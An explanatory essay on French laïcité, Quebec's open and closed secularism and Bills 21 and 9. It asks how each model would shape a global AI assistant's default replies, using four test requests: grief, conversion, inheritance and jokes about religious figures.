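# Competing models of secularism for globally deployed AI

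## What secularism is, and why it matters for an AI used everywhere

Secularism is a view about how political authority should relate to religion. Most secularists agree that a government should not base its authority on the truth of one faith, but they disagree about what this requires. French secularists want public institutions, and the people who work in them, to show no religious allegiance. American separationists want government neither to fund religion nor to interfere with it. Indian legislatures and courts reform religious customs in the name of a secular constitution. England has an official church whose bishops sit in Parliament, yet many people there think of their country as secular.

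These disagreements began with governments and citizens, but they now affect software too. A general-purpose AI assistant (a conversational system such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek) gets questions about faith, death and family from people who live under all of these arrangements, so its developer has to decide how it will respond.

### Secularisation, secularism and the secular state

Secularisation is a social process in which religion becomes less influential. Fewer people worship or say they believe, and others take over schools and hospitals that clergy once ran. Sociologists dispute how general the process is. It went far in Western Europe during the twentieth century but much less far in most of the world. The extent of secularisation is a question of fact, so people can measure it even if they regret it.

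In political theory, secularism is a doctrine about how the state should relate to religion. George Jacob Holyoake, an English freethinker, coined the word in 1851 for an ethic of improving life in this world without appeal to God, and people still sometimes call an unbeliever a secularist. But a devout person can hold the political doctrine. A Baptist may want officials kept away from religion for the sake of the church, and an Indian Muslim may defend the secular constitution as a minority's best protection. An unbeliever may also reject the doctrine. A government that closes places of worship to spread atheism has taken a side about religion, and most secularists would reject it.

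In a secular state, laws do not draw their authority from scripture, citizenship does not depend on faith, and clergy have no right to govern simply because they are clergy. States meet these conditions to different degrees.

The doctrine, the institution and the social process can exist without one another. The US Constitution has barred Congress from establishing a religion since 1791, yet the country has stayed more religious than most rich countries. India's constitution declares the country secular, but most Indians practise a religion. Denmark has a national Lutheran church, but attendance at its services is very low. A developer who knows how many people in a country believe in God therefore knows little about what its law permits or what its citizens expect of a public institution.

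### Establishment, separation and religious freedom

Establishment is official legal recognition of one religion or church by the state. The Church of England is the standard example, with the monarch as its supreme governor. Recognition can bring a church money and privileges, but it often also gives the state a say in how the church runs itself.

Separation means that the state and religious bodies are separate institutions. In its strict forms, the state pays no clergy, appoints no bishops and teaches no creed, and religious bodies hold no public power. People may support the same rule for different reasons, some to free the state from clerical control and others to free religion from government control.

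Religious freedom is a right that people hold against the state, whatever the state's own relation to religion. Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, prohibits without exception any coercion that would impair a person's freedom to have or adopt a religion. It also protects acting on a belief through worship, observance, practice and teaching, but states may limit such conduct by law where necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the rights of others.

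States combine the three in different ways. England has an established church and broad religious freedom. The United States also has broad religious freedom but bans the establishment of religion. France separates church and state and forbids pupils in state schools to wear conspicuous religious signs. Defenders of this rule see it as protecting pupils' freedom, while critics see it as violating that freedom. India has no official religion, and the same article of its constitution that guarantees freedom of religion lets the state open Hindu temples to all castes. Malaysia's constitution names Islam as the religion of the federation and allows other religions to be practised "in peace and harmony". Knowing whether a country calls itself secular or religious therefore answers few practical questions.

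### One assistant, many arrangements

More than 1 billion people use ChatGPT, according to *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* by OpenAI, the American company that makes it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026), a release on how consumers use ChatGPT for work, covers nearly 100 countries. But the usage map in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* leaves out countries where the company does not operate. The largest of these is China, where people use Chinese assistants, some of which also have many users abroad.

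An assistant answers much of what these people ask by default, meaning that neither the user nor the business deploying it has given instructions on the point. A user can ask for an answer from a Jewish standpoint, and a company that builds a Bible-study app on a general model can instruct the model to answer as a Protestant teacher would. Otherwise, the developer's training and written guidelines determine whether religion comes up and in what tone. The same default can reach a civil servant in Lyon and a seminary student in Lahore. The developer could vary the default by country or language, but somebody would still have to choose the variants.

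ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion each week, according to OpenAI's own analysis, which the press reported in October 2026. The Christian Post reviewed the analysis for *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). The shares by religion cover September 2025 to September 2026, and multiplying them by the weekly total gives a rough weekly volume for each religion.

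| Subject of the request | Share | Approximate requests a week |
|---|---|---|
| Islam | 45% | 32 million |
| Christianity | 34% | 24 million |
| Hinduism | 4% | 3 million |
| Judaism | 2% | 1.4 million |
| Buddhism | 1% | 0.7 million |
| Everything else | 14% | 10 million |

About 22 million requests a week were about studying religious texts. Another 16 million were about practices and holidays, and a similar number were about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Nearly half of the requests about Christianity concerned Bible passages, compared with 13% for worship, sermons or church practices.

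Seventy million requests a week is a small number for a billion users, fewer than one for every fourteen. It is still a great deal of religious instruction, and few institutions answer so many questions about so many faiths.

The figures count which religion people asked about, not which religion they follow. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* points out that some of the requests may come from people learning about a religion other than their own. Still, requests about Islam rose around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and requests about Christianity rose around Easter, which suggests that believers made many of them. Hindus are roughly one in seven of the world's people, but only 4% of the requests were about Hinduism. Fewer Hindu users, different habits, or a sorting method that misses requests in some languages could each explain that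 gap, and the published numbers do not show which did.

The table groups small religions together in its last row. Tejeda y Moreno (2026) raises this point in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, an article for the Pagan news site The Wild Hunt, and asks how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about minority practices. If a company's categories have no place for a faith, the company will find it hard to notice when its assistant treats that faith badly.

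OpenAI said alongside the numbers that AI should not become "an arbiter of religious truth or a replacement for spiritual guidance", because those roles belong to individuals, religious leaders and congregations. Many secularists would recognise this as a version of their own view, applied to a company instead of a government. But several governments license clergy, write sermons or issue official religious rulings, and they hold that the state also has a part in deciding what counts as sound religion. The statement also leaves most practical cases open, since an assistant that declines to rule on religious truth still has to respond to a person who asks about a funeral.

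### Why a model made for states does not transfer directly

Secularist doctrines respond to a problem about public power. A state taxes, punishes and employs people, runs schools and registers marriages. An AI assistant has none of these powers, so many secularist rules don't apply to it. A ban on funding religion is irrelevant because the assistant collects no taxes that could go to a church, and so are rules about headscarves and crucifixes, since it has no clerks to wear them.

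An AI assistant can raise religion when the user has not, describe what a tradition teaches, advise a person on what to do, judge whether a belief is true or a practice good, or refuse a request. Each of these has a rough counterpart in public life. Teachers in state schools describe religions, army and hospital chaplains advise, judges sometimes rule on whether a religious custom is lawful, and censors refuse. In most states, though, different people do these tasks under different rules, while an assistant may do all five in one conversation.

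An assistant also has less coercive power than a state. It cannot fine or imprison anyone, and a user who dislikes it can switch to another much more easily than a citizen can change country. Arguments against state religion that rest on coercion therefore apply only weakly to assistants, but arguments that rest on influence may apply better. People talk to an assistant in private and at length, often about things they would never tell an official, and a lean too slight to notice in one conversation can recur across millions of them. Arguments from equal standing also seem to apply. A Sikh user who finds that the assistant treats Christian habits as the norm has some of the same complaint that a Sikh citizen would have against a ministry that did the same.

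So a model of secularism applies to AI only through the reasons for its rules, and different reasons for the same rule can have different implications. France bans teachers in state schools from wearing religious signs. If the purpose is to protect pupils from pressure, the matching question for an assistant is whether replying in a believer's voice puts pressure on the user. If the purpose is to express the unity of the Republic, the rule doesn't apply to an American company's assistant, which doesn't represent the Republic.

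Silence about religion is the hardest part of state secularism to apply to an AI assistant. A tax office that never mentions God seems neutral, partly because nobody goes there for consolation. When people seek consolation from an assistant, whether its silence about religion is neutral depends on whether neutrality concerns the developer's aim, the effect on users or the reasons behind the answer, and secularists disagree about that.

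### Four test requests

Four messages that a user might send help show how the models of secularism differ. None comes with instructions from the user or a business about how to treat religion, so the reply depends on the AI's default.

1. The grief request: "My father died last month and I can't sleep or concentrate. How do I cope?"
2. The conversion request: "I grew up in one religion and I'm thinking of leaving it for another. Should I?"
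3. The inheritance request: "My family says our faith gives a daughter a smaller inheritance than a son. Are they right?"
4. The joke request: "Tell me a joke about", followed by the name of a revered religious figure such as Jesus, Muhammad, Krishna or Guru Nanak.

An assistant answering the grief request has to decide whether to mention religion at all. It could keep to sleep, friends and a bereavement counsellor, include prayer and mourning rites among the things that help some people, or ask whether the user has a faith. The user has not mentioned religion, so a count of requests by topic would probably miss this message, and the 70 million may understate how often the default matters. American researchers surveyed 1,125 adults and found that most expected religious perspectives in answers to ethical questions, but nearly all the models they tested offered none, according to Baylor University's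 *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark*. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reported that the researchers want models to recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them.

In the conversion request, the user raises religion and asks for advice. An assistant could give a verdict, help the user think through reasons and family consequences, or refer the user to clergy. A real user would name both religions, and the stakes depend on which they are. Some countries treat leaving Islam as a crime, and several Indian states regulate conversion, so in some places the most useful part of a reply may concern the user's safety. Swapping the two religions also tests whether the assistant is fair. An assistant that encourages a move from Islam to Christianity but urges caution about the reverse has taken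 a side, even if each reply looks reasonable on its own.

In the inheritance request, "Are they right?" raises at least three questions: what the faith teaches, what the country's law requires, and whether the rule is just. The classical schools of Islamic law, relying on a verse of the Quran, give a daughter half of a son's share. Jurists have traditionally explained the rule by a man's duty to support his family, but some modern reformers argue that this reason no longer applies, and so neither does the rule. Indian courts apply the Muslim rules of inheritance to Muslims, while French law gives sons and daughters equal claims on a parent's estate. An accurate reply about doctrine alone could leave a daughter in Marseille believing that she had no claim to an equal share.

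The joke request tests refusal. An assistant could write an affectionate joke, write a mocking one, or decline, and it may or may not treat all the figures the same way. The legal risk to the user varies widely by country. Insulting Muhammad carries a death sentence under Pakistani law, while Parliament abolished the offence of blasphemy in England and Wales in 2008. A developer whose assistant refuses all such jokes everywhere denies users in London something English law allows, but one whose assistant writes them everywhere may put users in Lahore in danger.

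## French laïcité: keeping religion out of public institutions

Laïcité is the French demand that public institutions have no religious allegiance. Of the models of secularism, it gives the clearest support to an AI assistant that does not bring up religion before the user does. Its defenders argue that clergy, relatives and neighbours have less influence over a person's conscience where nobody addresses that person as a believer.

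The constitution of 1958 calls France an "indivisible, secular, democratic and social" republic that respects all beliefs, but it does not define laïcité, and politicians from the far left to the far right claim the word. The historian Valentine Zuber, in AFP's *La laïcité, un concept explosif au coeur de la loi de 1905* (2025), says there are as many definitions as there are political philosophies. They differ mainly over who must refrain from religious expression. The narrower version restricts only the state, while the wider one also restricts citizens, at least in some places.

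### The defenders' case

Catherine Kintzler, a philosopher who has defended laïcité since the 1980s, starts from John Locke's 1689 letter on toleration. Locke separated civil from religious power but excluded atheists from the political community because he thought nobody could rely on them. At a parliamentary hearing (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Mme Catherine Kintzler*, 2021), Kintzler argued instead that people do not need to believe anything to form a political community. For her, a secular state therefore begins from a "zero space": it takes no position on belief or unbelief, and it does not base citizenship on an earlier bond of religion, ethnicity or custom. She judges whether a state is secular mainly by the legal, political and moral position of people who have no religion, because freedom of worship alone is not enough.

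The right not to belong therefore comes before the right to belong. Kintzler (2021) argues that people are free to join a community only if they are also free to leave it. She objects when groups demand special rights for people they regard as their own, because the groups then tend to impose special duties on those people too.

Kintzler requires only public authority to abstain from religion. Everywhere else, including in streets, shops and trains, people may express their beliefs freely under the ordinary law. She calls moving between these two settings "secular breathing". A pupil who takes off a religious sign on entering a state school and puts it back on when leaving escapes both the pressure of home and the uniformity of the state.

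Pupils are not officials, but Kintzler argues that they should abstain too, because they are at school to become independent, not to be served as customers. She says a teacher's first task is to show them somewhere other than where they come from. She told the Assemblée nationale about an aunt from an Italian immigrant family who liked school because she was not the daughter of the family there.

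Henri Peña-Ruiz, a philosopher who sat on the commission that proposed the 2004 ban on religious signs in schools, insists that there is only one laïcité. In the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Henri Peña-Ruiz* (2021), he gave it three parts: freedom of conscience, equal rights for believers, atheists and agnostics, and public authorities that pursue only the general interest. He also recalled a Muslim mother who asked him why she could not accompany a school trip in her headscarf. He asked whether she would want another parent to accompany her child in a T-shirt reading "atheist humanist". She said no, and he told her the same rule covered both. He applies the principle to Christians too, calling it an unfair privilege that the state funds private schools, most of them religious, and pays clergy in Alsace and Moselle.

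### The 1905 law

Under the Concordat, Napoleon's 1801 agreement with the Pope, the French state paid the clergy and nominated bishops. Republicans later broke the Catholic Church's hold on education. They created secular state schools in the 1880s, and in 1902 the government decided to close 2,500 Catholic schools, according to info.gouv.fr's *Le traitement médiatique de la laïcité* (2019).

The law of 9 December 1905 ended the Concordat across most of France. The text in Légifrance's *Loi du 9 décembre 1905* (1905) opens with two articles of principle:

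- Article 1: the Republic assures freedom of conscience, and it guarantees the free exercise of worship, subject only to restrictions that the law sets out in the interest of public order.
- Article 2: the Republic does not recognise, pay or subsidise any religion.

Both articles are about what the Republic does, and neither requires citizens to keep silent about religion. Kintzler stresses that a full stop separates freedom of conscience from freedom of worship in Article 1. She reads freedom of worship as one case of a wider freedom that unbelievers share. A later article punishes anyone who uses threats, or the loss of a job, to make another person practise a religion or give it up.

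The separation also had exceptions from the start. Article 2 itself lets public budgets pay for chaplains in schools, hospitals and prisons, where people could not otherwise attend worship. The Concordat still applies in Alsace and part of Lorraine, which belonged to Germany in 1905.

The word laïcité does not appear in the 1905 law, although the Conseil d'État (2004), France's highest administrative court, called the principle the law's keystone. Droits & Libertés' *La loi de 1905, de sa genèse à son dévoiement actuel* (2026), from the review of the French human rights league, calls the law a "conciliatory break" that took away the Catholic Church's official status without trying to subdue it. Pope Pius X still rejected the law, including its promise of freedom of conscience. Éduscol, the education ministry's website for teachers, presents state neutrality, set out in one of the two articles,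 as the means to the freedom of conscience set out in the other.

### From officials to pupils

French courts derived a duty of neutrality for officials from these principles. In 2000 the Council of State advised that state-school employees may not display religious belief at work, whatever their job. People who use public services have no such duty, so a woman may wear a headscarf when she collects her passport. A 2021 law extended officials' duty to private contractors that run public services.

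Pupils were at first free to express their religion at school. In 1989 a school in Creil, north of Paris, excluded three girls who would not take off their headscarves. The government asked the Council of State for advice, and the court replied that pupils' religious signs were not in themselves incompatible with laïcité. Schools could act only against pressure, provocation, proselytism or disorder. Kintzler helped to write a manifesto that urged teachers not to give in.

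Parliament changed the rule with the law of 15 March 2004, which bans pupils in state schools from wearing signs or clothing that conspicuously show a religious affiliation. The ban covers headscarves, skullcaps and large crosses, but not small pendants. Cadène, who was rapporteur of the government's former advisory body on laïcité, describes the other changes since 1905 as practical adjustments but considers this one more important because it applies to users of public services. The ban does not cover university students or parents, according to Le Courrier de France's *Le voile est déjà interdit dans plusieurs lieux en France* (2026).

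In August 2023 the education minister, Gabriel Attal, announced that the 2004 ban also covered the abaya, a long loose robe. Many Muslims regard it as a cultural garment, and it has no fixed religious meaning. In September the Council of State refused to suspend the measure, reasoning that pupils were wearing the abaya to affirm their religion. Headteachers now have to decide whether a long dress is a religious sign, which seems hard to do without assuming some girls are religious before they have said anything about their beliefs.

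The 2010 ban on covering the face in public rests on public order rather than laïcité, and it applies to motorcycle helmets as well as the niqab. The European Court of Human Rights upheld it in 2014 by 15 votes to 2, but accepted only the aim of "living together" as a justification, rejecting security, sexual equality and dignity.

### Sport and the street

The dispute has since extended to amateur athletes, who are neither officials nor pupils. In June 2023 the Council of State ruled on the French Football Federation's ban on headscarves in matches. It held that national team players have a duty of neutrality because they act for a public service. Other players have no such duty, but the federation may still restrict what they wear so that matches run smoothly. Le Courrier de France notes that the federation had not shown that any incident had occurred, so the ruling rests only on preventing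 incidents.

In February 2025 the Senate voted by 210 to 81 for a national ban on religious signs in sports competitions. The bill it sent to the lower house, *Proposition de loi visant à assurer le respect du principe de laïcité* (Assemblée nationale, 2025), covers departmental, regional and national competitions that federations organise. Parliament had not given it final approval by September 2026. Le Grip, Hoffman and colleagues (2025) tabled a similar bill, *Proposition de loi visant à renforcer le principe de laïcité*. Odoul, Auzanot and colleagues (2026) tried to add a rule on religious signs to a bill about professional sport through *Amendement n° AC168*, but nobody moved the amendment.

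Other proposals extend beyond sport. In December 2025, a committee of deputies considered a constitutional amendment that would define laïcité and create an official to defend it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 19*, 2025). In January 2026, the same committee took up a bill to ban the veiling of girls under 18 in public (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 27*, 2026). The far-right National Rally wants to fine women for wearing headscarves in public. According to Barbarit's *Sanctionner le port du voile par une amende* (2026), the party would put this to a referendum because the Constitutional Council would very probably strike down an ordinary law.

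Laïcité is a poor legal basis for banning religious dress in public spaces, because it binds the state, not private individuals. The Council of State took a similar view of public space in August 2016, when it suspended a seaside town's ban on full-body swimsuits because there was no real threat to public order. Jean-Éric Schoettl, a jurist, told Revue politique et parlementaire that people exaggerate the principle in opposite directions, some by thinking it confines religion to private life and others by thinking it obliges the state to show active goodwill to every faith.

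### The critics

Jean Baubérot, who founded the sociology of laïcité in France, sat on the same commission as Peña-Ruiz and was its only member to abstain on the final report. He thinks the 1905 law put the burden of neutrality on the state so that citizens could be free, and that the newer version of laïcité moves the burden to citizens. *Laïcité et signes religieux à l'école* summarises his argument that a ban on religious signs in schools may fit a republican logic and still be hard to square with freedom of conscience. He sees a school as a place where all differences meet, not as a sanctuary. Kintzler holds the opposite view, that school works by suspending those differences for a few hours a day.

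Cécile Laborde makes a more sympathetic criticism in *Critical Republicanism* (2008). She accepts the republican aim of protecting people from domination, but points out that the French state is less neutral than it supposes, since public holidays follow the Catholic calendar and most of the private schools it subsidises are Catholic. Requiring Muslims to be invisible in public institutions therefore burdens them more than others. She also thinks a headscarf ban treats girls who cover as victims without asking them, and would rather have schools teach pupils to question all authority, including the state's. Audard and Laborde later contrasted American separation, which protects religion from government, with a French version that many people now understand as protecting the state and the public sphere from religion. They treat the 2004 law as a key moment in the shift to this understanding.

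The burden falls mainly on Muslim women. Din (2026), in *Sport, scarves, and secularism*, calls this indirect discrimination, meaning a rule that is the same for everyone on paper but harms one group almost exclusively. Din's example is Salimata Sylla, captain of a women's basketball team, whom officials barred from a match in 2023 because of her headscarf. Amnesty International compared 38 European countries and found that only France banned religious headwear in sport. Droits & Libertés' *Le sport, « ciment de la nation »* (2025) objects to the Senate's bill on legal grounds, arguing that laïcité does not require such a ban and that the bill therefore departs from the principle in its title.

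The evidence on schools is mixed. Aala Abdelgadir and Vasiliki Fouka, whose 2020 study Din cites, found that the 2004 law made Muslim girls less likely to finish secondary school, which they link to feelings of being targeted. Éric Maurin and Nicolás Navarrete (2019) found that girls from Muslim families did better after a 1994 ministerial circular asked schools to ban ostentatious signs. The studies concern different measures in different years, so both could be right. Neither establishes how the law affected girls who did not want to cover but whose families wanted them to, the pupils its defenders have most in mind.

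Peña-Ruiz rejects the charge that the 2004 law targets Muslims. He says it covers all religious signs and considers it a scandal to call it a law on the veil. His reply answers complaints about the law's purpose better than complaints about its effect. A Catholic girl with a small cross and a Muslim girl with a headscarf face the same rule, but only the Muslim girl has to change what she wears.

Kintzler partly agrees with the critics. She condemns attempts to "cleanse" civil society of religion and says they usually single out Islam. She thinks that these attempts, and the opposite error of letting religion into public authority, have let the far right claim laïcité as its own. She would therefore oppose a ban on religious symbols in the street as firmly as Baubérot does, but she supports the 2004 law and would extend the neutrality requirement to parents who help on school trips.

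### What French guidance on AI requires

French public bodies have begun to write rules for officials who use AI, and these rarely mention religion. The *Guide d'usage de l'IA pour les agents publics de l'État* (2026) comes from DINUM, the state's digital directorate. Its five basic principles are that officials stay responsible for their decisions, that they keep sensitive data in authorised tools, that they tell recipients when they have used AI, that they use it only where it helps and with attention to bias, copyright and environmental cost, and that they get training. Neutrality is not among these principles, nor is it among those listed at the start of the Ministère de l'Intérieur's *Charte des usages éthiques de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), which include citizens' rights, transparency and action against discrimination.

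Neutrality applies to AI indirectly, because DINUM holds officials responsible for whatever they send, even if AI wrote it. If a tax inspector sent an AI-drafted letter that ended with a blessing, the inspector would presumably be responsible for the breach of neutrality. INSP's *Chartes d'usage de l'intelligence artificielle*, the rules of the institute that trains senior civil servants, explicitly bases the use of AI on public-service ethics and names neutrality first.

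Académie d'Orléans-Tours' *Cadre d'usage de l'IA en éducation*, a summary of the education ministry's 2025 framework for schools, tells users not to use AI if they cannot judge whether its point of view is impartial. This is hard to judge on religious topics, because an answer can be biased by what it leaves out. The ministry also wants AI in education to respect the values of the Republic, according to the Académie de Paris, and French officials usually count laïcité among those values.

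### The grief and conversion requests

If a resident sent the grief request to an assistant on a French town hall's website, the assistant would be speaking for a public body, so the official's duty would apply. It would offer advice about sleep, friends, a doctor and bereavement groups, and would neither recommend prayer nor ask whether the user has a faith. Similarly, the French state has not asked about religion in a census since 1872. Kintzler recalls that her teachers taught the class about Luther and Calvin without ever supposing that a pupil might identify with either.

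But the law does not require complete silence about religion. If the user replied that her father was Catholic and asked how to arrange a Mass, the assistant could tell her how to find the parish, since answering a question shows no allegiance. Public hospitals also tell patients that chaplains are available. Telling all users that some mourners find help in a religious community, without urging anyone to seek it, looks much like the hospital's notice.

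CNFPT, which trains local government staff, teaches that freedom of conscience obliges public institutions not to intervene in anyone's convictions, so the same assistant could not recommend either religion to the user asking about conversion, or advise against converting. But laïcité does hold that the user is free to choose. The assistant could explain that French law protects the decision and punishes threats meant to prevent it, and could say where to get help if relatives react badly. Kintzler would have reason to object if the assistant simply referred the user to the clergy of their current religion, because that would return the decision to the group the user is thinking of leaving.

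Laïcité does not bind an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, which a private company offers to the public. The 1905 law restrains the Republic and leaves booksellers, newspapers and therapists free to talk about faith. The Court of Cassation, France's highest court for private disputes, confirmed in 2014 that laïcité does not apply to employees of private firms. Kintzler's theory leads to the same result, because a private assistant belongs to civil society, where free expression is the rule. Requiring it to keep silent about religion would extend the state's abstention to everybody else, an error she calls secular extremism.

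Only the wider version of laïcité, which also covers pupils, could therefore justify a private assistant's reticence about religion. The argument would be that an assistant, like a school, shapes how people think, so it should never address them as believers. This has some force for a homework assistant that children use. It is weaker for adults, because Kintzler's reason for binding pupils is that they are not consumers, whereas adults using a chatbot are. Even people who want religion kept to private life have little reason to exclude it from a private conversation about a father's death.

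Laïcité's objection to presuming a person's faith applies better to an AI assistant than its silence about religion does. An assistant that guessed from a user's name or language that she was Muslim, and then offered Muslim mourning rites, would assign her to a community she may have left. It can avoid this and still mention religion. Laborde's criticism also applies to an answer that omits religion, because a believer may find that it leaves out the help she would have turned to first, an omission that a user without religion may not notice.

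## Quebec's dispute over open and closed secularism

Quebec, Canada's mainly French-speaking province, borrowed the word laïcité from France, but Quebecers disagree about whether a teacher in a headscarf breaches it. Open secularism requires only institutions to be neutral, so the teacher may keep her headscarf, while closed secularism also requires the people who work in those institutions to look neutral. "Closed" is the opponents' label, and supporters usually call their view simply laïcité.

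### Why Quebec split

Until the 1960s the Catholic Church ran most of French Quebec's schools and hospitals. The provincial government took them over within about a decade, and many nuns who went on teaching stopped wearing their habits. Quebecers who remember that period, especially women, often associate religious authority with limits on their lives.

Canada has no counterpart to the French law of 1905, and its courts derived the state's duty of neutrality from freedom of religion, which the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms has protected since 1982. In 2006 the Supreme Court relied on that freedom when it let a Sikh pupil in Montreal carry a kirpan, a ceremonial dagger, under his clothes. Quebec therefore had a French ideal of public life but was governed by Canadian law on individual rights, and the two supported different answers about religious dress. French speakers are a majority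 in Quebec but a minority in Canada, and many of them see Canadian multiculturalism as reducing them to one minority among many.

After months of press stories about religious exemptions, the premier asked the historian Gérard Bouchard and the philosopher Charles Taylor to lead a public inquiry. Their report, *Building the Future* (2008), examined 21 of the most publicised cases and found that public perceptions seriously distorted the facts in 15 of them. It recommended open secularism, with teachers, nurses and other public employees free to wear religious signs. It made an exception for judges, prosecutors, police officers, prison guards and the presiding officers of the National Assembly, Quebec's legislature, who should not wear them because they embody the state's authority.

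The commissioners also wanted to remove the crucifix that had hung above the Assembly president's chair since 1936. The Assembly voted unanimously the same day to keep it, and it stayed until 2019. Taylor withdrew his support for the exception in 2017, after a gunman killed six people at a Quebec City mosque, because he thought any such ban now stigmatised Muslims. Bouchard still defended the compromise.

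### Ends and means

Taylor and Jocelyn Maclure, a philosopher who had worked for the commission, set out the theory behind open secularism in *Secularism and Freedom of Conscience* (2011 in English). They argue that secularism has two ends, equal respect for all citizens and freedom of conscience, and that state neutrality and the separation of church and state are means to those ends. They think people often treat the means as valuable in themselves, and then defend separation or neutrality even where it damages equal respect or freedom of conscience.

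Someone who treats neutrality as an end judges a teacher's headscarf by whether it is neutral, which it plainly is not. Maclure and Taylor instead consider how a ban would affect the people concerned. It would make the teacher choose between her profession and a religious duty, and it would protect pupils' consciences only if seeing a headscarf put pressure on them. A rule against preaching in class would deal with a teacher who tried to convert pupils. Maclure and Taylor see no reason to assume that a teacher with visible convictions is less fair than one whose convictions are hidden. They accept that a teacher may have to show her face, but because teaching depends on communication, not because of neutrality.

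They also extend freedom of conscience to serious non-religious convictions. A prisoner who refuses meat on moral grounds has the same kind of claim to a suitable meal as one who refuses it on religious grounds.

Their scheme rules out banning a sign simply because it is religious, but it does not settle the dispute by itself. A supporter of the ban can accept that neutrality is only a means and still argue that pupils need neutral-looking teachers to form their own views. The disagreement is then about how much pressure a visible sign creates, which is partly a factual question.

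### The case for neutral appearance

A person facing a police officer or judge cannot choose a different one or inspect the official's motives. Defenders of closed secularism argue that a visible religious allegiance gives that person a reason to doubt the official's fairness, and that public trust suffers even if the official is scrupulous. They often compare religious signs to party badges, which civil servants do not wear at work. Supporters of open secularism reply that taking off a badge is a small sacrifice, while some believers regard a turban or headscarf as an obligation.

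*Jugement de la Cour suprême sur la Loi 21* (2026), a statement by the Rassemblement pour la laïcité, a coalition that supports the ban, relies on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling against the city of Saguenay. The coalition reads the ruling as requiring the state's representatives to be neutral "in fact and in appearance". The case concerned a mayor who opened council meetings with a prayer, which is an official act. The ruling also distinguished institutions, which must be neutral, from private individuals, who need not be. A teacher is partly a representative of an institution and partly a private individual.

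The coalition's argument about pupils is more direct. Parents of Muslim origin testified that a teacher in a hijab put moral pressure on their children and conveyed a stereotyped view of Muslim women. Their testimony is evidence against the claim that only majority prejudice supports the ban, but it doesn't show how common such experiences are.

Other defenders argue on democratic grounds that every country's public culture reflects its majority's history, and that a people that freed its schools from one church may decide that no religion will regain authority there. Quebec's legislature adopted a version of this argument in 2026, when it added to the preamble of its secularism law that laïcité is "a foundation of national integration". But the majority's own religious heritage has received gentler treatment, as the Assembly's vote on the crucifix shows, and this weakens the argument.

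### Bill 21 and Bill 9

In 2013, a Parti Québécois government proposed banning conspicuous religious signs for all public employees, but it lost power before the bill could pass. The next nationalist government, under François Legault, passed a narrower ban in June 2019 as part of the Act respecting the laicity of the State, known as Bill 21. The Act bases laïcité on four principles: separation, neutrality, equality, and freedom of conscience and religion. These closely match Maclure and Taylor's four, but the Act does not rank ends above means, as they do.

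Section 6 of Quebec's Act Respecting the Laicity of the State prohibits certain officials, including public school teachers and principals, police officers, prosecutors and government lawyers, from wearing religious symbols at work (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2019). The Act leaves the rules for provincial judges to their own council. A symbol counts as religious if the wearer connects it with a belief, or if others would reasonably take it to refer to a religion, so the ban covers both a turban and a small cross under a shirt. Trainee teachers are exempt, and a grandfather clause protects people who already held their jobs (The Canadian Encyclopedia, *Bill 21 (An Act Respecting the Laicity of the State)*).

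The Assembly expected challenges under the Charter, so it invoked section 33, the "notwithstanding clause". The clause lets a legislature keep a law in force for renewable five-year periods even if it conflicts with certain Charter rights, including freedom of religion and equality.

Bill 9, which the Assembly passed on 2 April 2026, extends the ban and adds restrictions on worship (Québec Official Publisher, *An Act respecting the reinforcement of laicity in Québec*, 2026). The Assembly again invoked the notwithstanding clause (Christian Legal Fellowship, *Québec passes Bill 9*).

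| Who or where | Rule | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Public-school teachers, police, prosecutors | No religious symbols at work | Bill 21 |
| Staff of childcare centres and subsidised private schools | No religious symbols at work, with some protection for existing staff | Bill 9 |
| Universities and colleges | No religious practice on the premises, with some exceptions for rented space; faces uncovered | Bill 9 |
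| Public roads and parks | No collective worship without the municipality's permission | Bill 9 |
| Subsidised private schools | No religious basis for ordinary lessons or for selecting pupils and staff | Bill 9 |

Staff at Montreal's transit agency used to pray in four wellness rooms that were also for meditation, relaxation and yoga. Under Quebec's worship rules, they have not been allowed to pray anywhere on the agency's property since 1 September, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec prayer restrictions reshape rules at transit agency, universities* (2026), and the Université de Montréal will ask people who want to pray to leave campus. If meditation is still allowed where silent prayer is not, the rule disadvantages religion instead of treating all convictions alike. Christian Legal Fellowship, an association of Christian lawyers, argued to legislators that neutrality should protect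 believers' equal access to public space. The rules on school subsidies start in 2029, but Loyola High School in Montreal has already decided to give up its provincial funding, according to Della Corte's *Loi sur la laïcité* (2026).

### The Supreme Court ruling

The English Montreal School Board challenged Bill 21 because it could no longer hire qualified teachers who wore religious symbols. The board's *Bill 21 in the Supreme Court of Canada* (2026) describes these teachers as overwhelmingly Muslim women. In April 2021 a trial judge upheld most of the law but exempted English-language school boards, citing their constitutional right to minority-language education. The Quebec Court of Appeal removed that exemption in February 2024.

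The Supreme Court of Canada upheld Quebec's secularism law on 27 November 2026. Six of the seven judges found the use of the notwithstanding clause valid, according to the Court's summary of *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026). Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote that a legislature does not have to justify invoking the clause, according to CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026). All seven judges struck down one provision, the ban on face coverings for members of the Assembly, because the clause cannot override democratic rights.

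The judges disagreed most about women's equality. Section 28 of the Charter guarantees its rights equally to both sexes "notwithstanding anything in this Charter". The court held, 4 to 3, that section 28 only guides the interpretation of other rights and so could not invalidate the law. Macfarlane (2026), in *What the Supreme Court got right, and very wrong*, points out that a draft of the Charter let legislatures override section 28, and that the drafters removed that power after feminist organisations lobbied against it. Rassemblement pour la laïcité welcomed the holding as a victory for women because it believes laïcité protects them from religious rules that subordinate them.

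A different majority of four decided that courts may declare that a law violates Charter rights even while the notwithstanding clause keeps it in force. The court made no such declaration about Bill 21 and did not decide whether its ban violates freedom of religion, although two judges would have said that the ban treats visible religious minorities as less worthy of taking part in Quebec society. The ruling allows Quebec to keep the law for now, but it does not establish that closed secularism is compatible with the Charter.

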